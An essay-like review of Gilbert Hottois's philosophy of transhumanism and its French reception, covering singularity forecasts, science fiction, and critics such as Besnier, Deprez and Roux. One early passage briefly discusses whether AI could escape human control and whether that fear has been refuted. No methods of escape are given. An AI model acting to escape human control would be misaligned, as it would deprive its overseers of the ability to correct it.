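Hottois's argument has less force against predictions of when something will happen. People can often forecast how fast something will change without knowing what will cause the change. Engineers could expect processors to keep getting faster without knowing how the next generation would work. Such trends can fail, so forecasters should give a range of dates with probabilities. Hottois's claims about invention rule out certainty that something will happen in 2045, but they allow an even chance that it will happen by then.

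The argument is also weakest in the short term. Next year's techniques will rest mostly on knowledge that exists today, while techniques further in the future will depend more on knowledge that does not yet exist. Hottois's reasoning is therefore strongest against claims about the very distant future, including his own confident comparison with Palaeozoic life.

Unpredictability also gives no reason to expect slow change, because if nobody can foresee the results of research, nobody can rule out an early breakthrough. Hottois did expect the transformation of humans to be slow and full of trial and error, but in Missa's account he was describing the biological route. Human generations take decades, and an experiment on human genes may need a lifetime to show its effects, whereas software has no such limit. Treating evolution as the relevant timescale assumes that machines will not change the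 pace, which believers in an intelligence explosion dispute.

Trial and error does suggest a better objection to the speed explosion. The sum stays below four years if the time needed for each improvement shrinks in proportion to the speed of thought, but factories, clinical trials and laboratory work do not speed up that way. A machine that thought a thousand times faster than a person would still have to wait for a cell culture to grow. The objection is strong for medicine and new hardware, and weaker for programs that a machine can write and test entirely on a computer.

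Hottois's argument counts against certainty and detailed pictures of the future, but it does not refute near-term forecasts with honest probabilities. Hottois and the singularity's supporters agree that people cannot see past a certain point. Hottois thinks that point is already here, because research is unpredictable now, while Kurzweil puts it decades ahead.

The French computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia attacked the singularity more directly in *Le mythe de la singularité*, which came out in the same year as Hottois's book. Deprez credits him with refuting the fear that AI will escape human control. Ganascia's conclusion is much stronger than Hottois's argument could support. A critic can call a dated prophecy a myth by showing that its author cannot know the date, but dismissing the fear of losing control requires showing that future systems will remain controllable. This is itself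 a prediction about techniques that do not yet exist, and if Hottois is right about invention, it needs as much defence as the prophecy of a singularity.

Although Hottois considered the future opaque, he thought people could still make decisions about technology. In a second book published in 1984, on ethics in a technological world, he described three courses: try everything that technoscience makes possible, preserve humans as nature made them, or try some possibilities according to a criterion. He chose the third, and his criterion was to preserve the ethical sense, by which he meant people's feeling that human beings have value because they are the source of all value. This criterion is attractive because it does not require a complete picture of the future, but people would still have to judge in advance which techniques could destroy that feeling. "Differential technological development",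 a principle Hottois discusses in his section on Bostrom, also requires some foresight. It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them.

### The place of science fiction

Hottois thought that people cannot predict which future will come but can at least think through many possible ones. He valued science fiction for this, which explains why the book gives the genre a part of its own. As a boy, Missa reports, he did not take its stories for reality, but he imagined that such things would become feasible later. He first learned about science largely from novelists such as Stanisław Lem and Arthur C. Clarke, and from popular science and futurology, including Toffler's.

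The hero of Hottois's novel *Species Technica* is André Gillian, a Brussels philosopher who has cautiously supported research into using technology to surpass humans. He discovers that a network of scientists is secretly trying to build humanity's successor (Missa, 2021). They want to couple computers with human nerve tissue in a "cybernetic mosaic", which will then instruct them how to create an "entity of the future". Hottois wrote the novel in 1981, sixteen years after Good's article, and it has a similar idea in which people build a superior intelligence that designs what comes next.

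The scientists' director has taken the brain of Gillian's son for the machine. Gillian tries to destroy it, but the director's followers capture him and drive him insane by artificial means. In the abstract, Gillian could support the surpassing of humans without specifying what sacrifices it might require. The plot confronts him with a particular sacrifice, and his theory does not help him. This does not refute the theory, since a successor could be built without stealing a child's brain, but the story raises the question of consent more forcefully than a list of principles would. Gérard Klein, who assessed the manuscript, found it too conceptual for a science-fiction series aimed at the general public.

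Hottois also used other people's novels in this way. In an article for the foresight journal *Futuribles*, Hottois (2017) discussed recent books about cyborgs, superhumans and other characters changed by computing or genetic engineering, some for therapy and some to try to go beyond the human. He drew out the philosophical questions that the characters ask or the plots imply, such as what a person is. In his last manuscript, on the history and philosophy of science fiction, he argued that trans/posthumanism is the underlying philosophy of the genre around the turn of the millennium. He found both utopian hope (for example in Greg Egan and Iain Banks) and apocalyptic dread in this fiction.

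However, novelists choose futures that provide conflict, so they write more often about rebellious machines and stolen brains than about a drug that slightly improves memory over thirty years. Readers who treated science fiction as a sample of likely futures would expect too many catastrophes and too few dull changes. Science fiction is better at showing what a possibility would mean for the people living through it than at showing how probable it is.

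Ideas also move from fiction into forecasting. Kammerer traces the term "singularity" to Vinge and describes how, in the 1990s and especially the 2000s, scientists, industrialists and philosophers took over a discussion that had belonged to science fiction. The editors' three-way rule is most useful here, because we can't judge how likely an idea is from its origin in fiction or its adoption by engineers.

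Ganascia, a critic who regards the singularity as a myth, has moved in the opposite direction. Under the name Gabriel Naëj, he published a work of fiction, *Ce matin, maman a été téléchargée* ("This morning, Mum was uploaded"). *La notion de fiction posthumaniste* lists an interview about it with Mara Magda Maftei under the title "Une conscience désincarnée" ("A disembodied consciousness").

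## The book's place in the French-language debate

By January 2018 transhumanism was fashionable in France, with broadcasts, special issues of magazines and a stream of books. Deprez, reviewing Hottois's 2017 study that month, thought few of these works were properly philosophical, and that the philosophers who had written about transhumanism were very critical of it. Deprez's two examples are Jean-Michel Besnier, who in *Demain les posthumains* (2009) finds a revival of Gnostic dualism in transhumanism, and Éric Sadin, who in *L'humanité augmentée* (2013) sees it as turning life into digital data.

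Academics gave the subject a little more attention than "few" suggests. The Brussels group had published its volume on enhancement in 2009. In September 2015, the same year as the *Encyclopédie*, the Lyon journal *Éthique, politique, religions* published a 175-page issue on transhumanism, edited by Francesco Paolo Adorno and Jean-Yves Goffi.

The claim about hostility is better supported. The Université de Lille's 2020 reading list has 33 printed books, and several have critical titles, such as *Homme augmenté, humanité diminuée* ("Enhanced man, diminished humanity"), a book on the transhumanists' "suicidal promises", and Olivier Rey's *Leurre et malheur du transhumanisme* ("The delusion and misfortune of transhumanism"). In the foreword to Rey's lecture *L'avenir du transhumanisme* (2020), the philosopher Dominique Lecourt warned that the definition of a human being was in danger.

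### What the critics were aiming at

*Malédiction des objets absents* (Dorthe, 2019), a doctoral thesis for Lausanne and Paris I, studies people who call themselves transhumanists. Dorthe spent years doing fieldwork with the Association française transhumaniste (AFT), and came to see the surrounding debate as polarised and virulent, and its participants as oddly forgetful. They rarely described transhumanism as a movement of activists with associations and meetings, and instead pointed vaguely to distant powers such as Silicon Valley. They argued at length about implants and intelligent machines but paid little attention to the actual devices. When Dorthe asked a conference speaker, who had cited the philosophical classics with precision, where her information on transhumanism came from, she was angry at the question.

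Marc Roux, presenting the view of the Association française transhumaniste (AFT) in a talk, *Entre le désir d'améliorer l'homme et la peur de le perdre* (2017), says that French critics discovered transhumanism in the early 2000s but described it as it had been at its origin, when it was Californian and libertarian and had little interest in inequality or the environment. The movement had begun to change in the late 1990s. Roux cites internal surveys of an international association with about 2,000 members, in which more than 40 per cent identified with "technoprogressivism", roughly left-wing transhumanism, and about 20 per cent were libertarians.

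Roux also blames translation, because American transhumanists use "posthuman" to mean only a greatly enhanced human, whereas many French-language critics took it to mean something that comes after humans and must therefore be inhuman. The Encyclopédie is closer to the critics on this point, since posthumans in its publisher's description are as remote from us as we are from fossil life.

Roux is defending his own side, though the survey figures are specific. He weakens his complaint by conceding that transhumanism is put into practice mostly by the big technology companies, where he thinks the older libertarian outlook survives. The AFT, by contrast, had only just passed a hundred members. A critic worried about what will happen to human bodies therefore has good reason to look at the companies first, whatever the activists believe.

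### Besnier's case against posthumanism

Besnier, a leading critic, also contributed to the Encyclopédie, according to Blackwell's list of authors. This is some evidence that the editors did not exclude opponents. It has not been established what he wrote there, but he gave a full version of his argument in a 2023 lecture, *L'avenir du posthumanisme ou les limites de l'humain*.

Besnier starts by asking why anyone would want to stop being human. Günther Anders, a German philosopher of technology, described a "Promethean shame" that people feel before the things they manufacture, which outperform them. Manufactured things are also replaceable, while each person is unique and so bound to die. Anders told of a dying man who asked whether he could be preserved like tinned fruit. Besnier thinks transhumanism answers this wish by promising to control birth and to abolish suffering, illness, ageing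 and finally death. He concludes that removing all of these amounts to removing the human.

Some Gnostic sects in the first two centuries of Christianity taught that a clumsy or malicious maker had botched the Creation and that someone would have to do it again. Besnier sees the same idea in transhumanism, whose followers he thinks want a rupture rather than progress. In his view, progress would preserve humanity's chances, whereas transhumanists are waiting for a leap, such as the arrival of a machine conscious of itself. He therefore denies that they are heirs of the Enlightenment, though the Encyclopédie's description says they like to claim that ancestry.

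The argument about rupture works well against people who look forward to the singularity, but less well against gradual enhancement. Someone who takes a drug that slows ageing, and whose children take a better one, never waits for a leap, and the Encyclopédie's description allows for people to become posthuman gradually without anyone noticing. Besnier could reply that the end result is the same, but then he would be objecting to the result and would no longer have a reason to deny that the steps towards it are progress.

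Besnier's own distinction between repair and enhancement also shortens his list of things that make us human. After the lecture, Michel Hannoun, a doctor and former member of parliament, said that his glasses, hip prosthesis and stents already made him an enhanced man. Besnier answered that glasses and a hip prosthesis had only repaired him, by restoring what is normal for the species. An enhanced person would gain something new, such as a bat's echolocation through imported genes, or the ability to go for days without sleep. By that test, curing any number of diseases is still repair, so illness and much suffering drop off the list, leaving mainly ageing and death.

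The remaining, narrower claim is that beings who did not age or die would not be human in any sense worth keeping. Besnier supports it by calling for renewed respect for vulnerability and for a "finitist" idea of the human. He links this to a political fear that the species will split into the privileged and the "chimpanzees of the future", a phrase his regular opponent Laurent Alexandre uses for people who fail to keep up with artificial intelligence. The fear is reasonable, but it concerns inequality, and a society could divide over enhanced intelligence even if everyone in it still died at eighty.

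Besnier is more careful than some of his allies. When an audience member suggested that posthumanism was a modernised Nazism, he agreed that both wish for a new man but said he saw no totalitarian project, since transhumanists are generally libertarians who regard the state as obsolete. He named Elon Musk and Zoltan Istvan, who ran for US president as a transhumanist. Six years earlier, Roux had complained about critics who describe the whole movement by its libertarian wing.

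### Studying the movement for itself

Deprez reports that Goffi, in his preface to Hottois's 2017 book, recommends studying transhumanism "pour lui-même" (for itself) and not as a symptom of something else. Besnier's lecture is an example of the approach Goffi rejects. Besnier opens by saying that his subject is representations and fantasies, and Dorthe's survey of the literature discusses him in a section on philosophers who treat transhumanism as a symptom.

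Hottois drew on the theorists he considered best and set aside the prophetic and commercial rhetoric common in transhumanist books, because it provokes "procès faciles" (easy trials). His approach differs from Besnier's in its treatment of Kevin Warwick, a British engineer who had a chip implanted in his arm that let him open a door at a distance. In Deprez's account, Hottois's chapter on art and experiment presents the chip as a glimpse of what transhumans would be. Besnier brings up a more alarming ambition, Warwick's hope of replacing language with direct communication between brains, on the grounds that language allows people to lie and disagree.

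Besnier's diagnosis can't settle whether longer lives would be desirable. Shame may explain why people long for a body that doesn't wear out, but a person can want something for a bad reason and still be right that it is good. Hottois's method can address whether longer lives are desirable, but it reveals little about what companies will sell or what most transhumanists believe. In his introduction to *Philosophie et idéologies trans/posthumanistes*, he calls the approach philosophical, "ni historique ni socio-politique", though informed by both kinds of study (quoted in Randriamananjanahary's 2018 review for a journal at Université Laval in Quebec). Dorthe's complaint about the missing activists also applies to a book about the best theorists, who are no more typical of the movement than the worst.

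### Deprez's two objections

Deprez admired the 2017 book and called it the reference work on the subject, but raised two objections. The review mentions the Encyclopédie only as a predecessor, so neither objection is about the encyclopedia.

Competition for jobs can undermine the freedom not to enhance oneself. Suppose a drug lets office workers concentrate for twelve hours. The first to take it gains an advantage. Once everyone takes it, the advantage disappears, but they all need the drug to keep their jobs, including those who would have preferred to refuse it. Transhumanists usually answer the worry about a two-tier society by promising enhancement for all, but in this example the problem arises because everyone is enhanced.

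According to Randriamananjanahary, Hottois's chapter on politics covers injustice and the question of regulation, on which transhumanists disagree. Any answer to the race to enhance would have to come from regulation, since no individual can leave the race but a rule binding everyone could stop it. Neither review reports that Hottois gave an answer. Deprez adds that Hottois sees improvement as both an individual right and a collective duty. If this means that society must make enhancement available, people could still refuse it, but a duty on each person to enhance would make refusal even harder.

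Roux accepts that enhancement could deepen inequality, but says that societies have always used new technology to serve the powerful first. That is fair as history, but it doesn't remove the danger. He also warns against confusing the transhumanist question, whether humans have a fixed essence, with the political one. Deprez's example suggests that the two are hard to separate, because an employer can decide in practice what a worker is free to become.

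The other objection is to Hottois's denial that transhumanism is a utopia. Deprez replies that a doctrine of endless progress is still a utopia if it tries to change the present to fit its vision of the future. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Hottois thinks a utopia must end in a paradise after which history stops, while Deprez requires only a guiding vision. Deprez's definition would cover most political movements with distant aims, so calling transhumanism a utopia is a weak criticism by itself.

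Deprez makes a stronger point in asking whether Hottois's description matches real transhumanists. Hottois admitted that the movement's rhetoric is utopian, with prophetic overtones, but then described a cautious, experimental philosophy, partly because of the theorists he chose. However, Roux's account of the AFT gives his description some independent support. Many of the association's members reject talk of a final victory over death, and it does not support cryonics, the freezing of dead bodies in the hope of reviving them. Roux himself calls the singularity a kind of spiritual doctrine of the last days. Some transhumanists, at least in France, do fit Hottois's description, although Kurzweil does not.

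### How neutral was the chief editor?

Missa counts Hottois as a transhumanist, while Deprez notes that he never called himself one. Both can be right, since Missa is describing what Hottois thought. Page 286 of the 2017 book has evidence for both. It contains the "best bet" hypothesis on which Missa relies and the sentence Randriamananjanahary quotes, "Penser ne signifie pas adhérer" (to think does not mean to adhere). In the rest of that sentence, thinking includes taking a position in a nuanced way.

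Randriamananjanahary concludes that Hottois stands above the quarrel. That seems too generous, since calling a course of action the best bet means taking a side, even with reservations. Missa goes too far in the other direction when he describes Hottois as a transhumanist philosopher from adolescence until his death. He finds the same choice already in the 1976 thesis, but Hottois added there that he did not mean to exalt it, and as a boy he loved science fiction but was not yet defending a philosophy.

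A study published by the French publisher L'Harmattan in November 2020 opposes trans/posthumanism but classifies Hottois as Missa does. Its summary, on the site of the bookseller Lavoisier (2020), places Hottois's "second scientific life" among the trans/posthumanist ideologies. It accuses these ideologies of enslaving human nature and calls for "biopolitical regulation" to preserve the idea of the human. Missa, who was giving a eulogy for a friend, and the hostile author each had a use for the label, but their agreement suggests that it is probably about right.

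The Encyclopédie's chief editor was sympathetic to one side. He also considered that side's best authors patiently, and in 2013 had declined to discuss absolute rejections of enhancement. This is evidence against his neutrality, but it doesn't establish whether the book was neutral, since it had two other editors and at least one prominent critic among its authors. An editor's sympathies matter most in the choice of entries and contributors. A fair test of the book's neutrality would be whether the entries on the critics' own concepts, such as finitude or human nature, were written by people who take those concepts seriously.

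### Reviews, citations and libraries

No review of the Encyclopédie has been found. Reviews of Hottois's 2017 book show how easily the Encyclopédie was overlooked. Deprez gives only its title and editors. Randriamananjanahary mentions that Hottois had edited a dictionary and an encyclopedia of bioethics, and names the short 2014 essay as the forerunner of the 2017 book, but doesn't mention the Encyclopédie, which covers the same subject as that book. In his eulogy, Missa counts the Encyclopédie among Hottois's three late works on transhumanism, but he co-edited it.

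The CID Grand-Hornu exhibition catalogue cites Goffette's entry, so at least one reader outside the editors' circle of philosophers found it worth consulting. The Université de Lille had a copy on its humanities shelves and recommended it in 2020, alongside works by Besnier, Sadin and Rey. Students there could find the book, but the library's selection isn't evidence that they read it or that a course assigned it. Other citations may be hard to trace, because scholars usually cite an encyclopedia entry under its author's name, and catalogues disagree on the volume's title.

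Later French-language books cover similar ground. *Qu'est-ce que le transhumanisme ?* (Gallerand, 2021), an introduction also published by Vrin, has sections on "anthropotechnie" and "médecine d'amélioration", terms that also appear in the Encyclopédie's headings. Both terms were in circulation before 2015, Goffette having used one in the title of his 2009 chapter, and the contents pages of Gallerand's book show no debt to the Encyclopédie. The book sets out the transhumanist project, then the objections of the bioconservatives, who would reject or strictly limit the alteration of humans, and then replies to those objections at slightly greater length.

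Franck Damour and David Doat's *Transhumanisme : quel avenir pour l'humanité ?* (2018) is also on the Lille list, but neither appearing on the same list nor sharing an opinion is evidence of influence. According to the synopsis at Blackwell's of one French-language book on the controversy, public polemic has hardened the two camps at the expense of nuance, and transhumanism is neither the straw man of its critics nor the idealised picture of its promoters. Hottois would have agreed, but the idea need not have come from him. The L'Harmattan study certainly responds to Hottois, since its summary names him. However, the summary does not mention the Encyclopédie, and the study's author would have found plenty to oppose in Hottois's own books.
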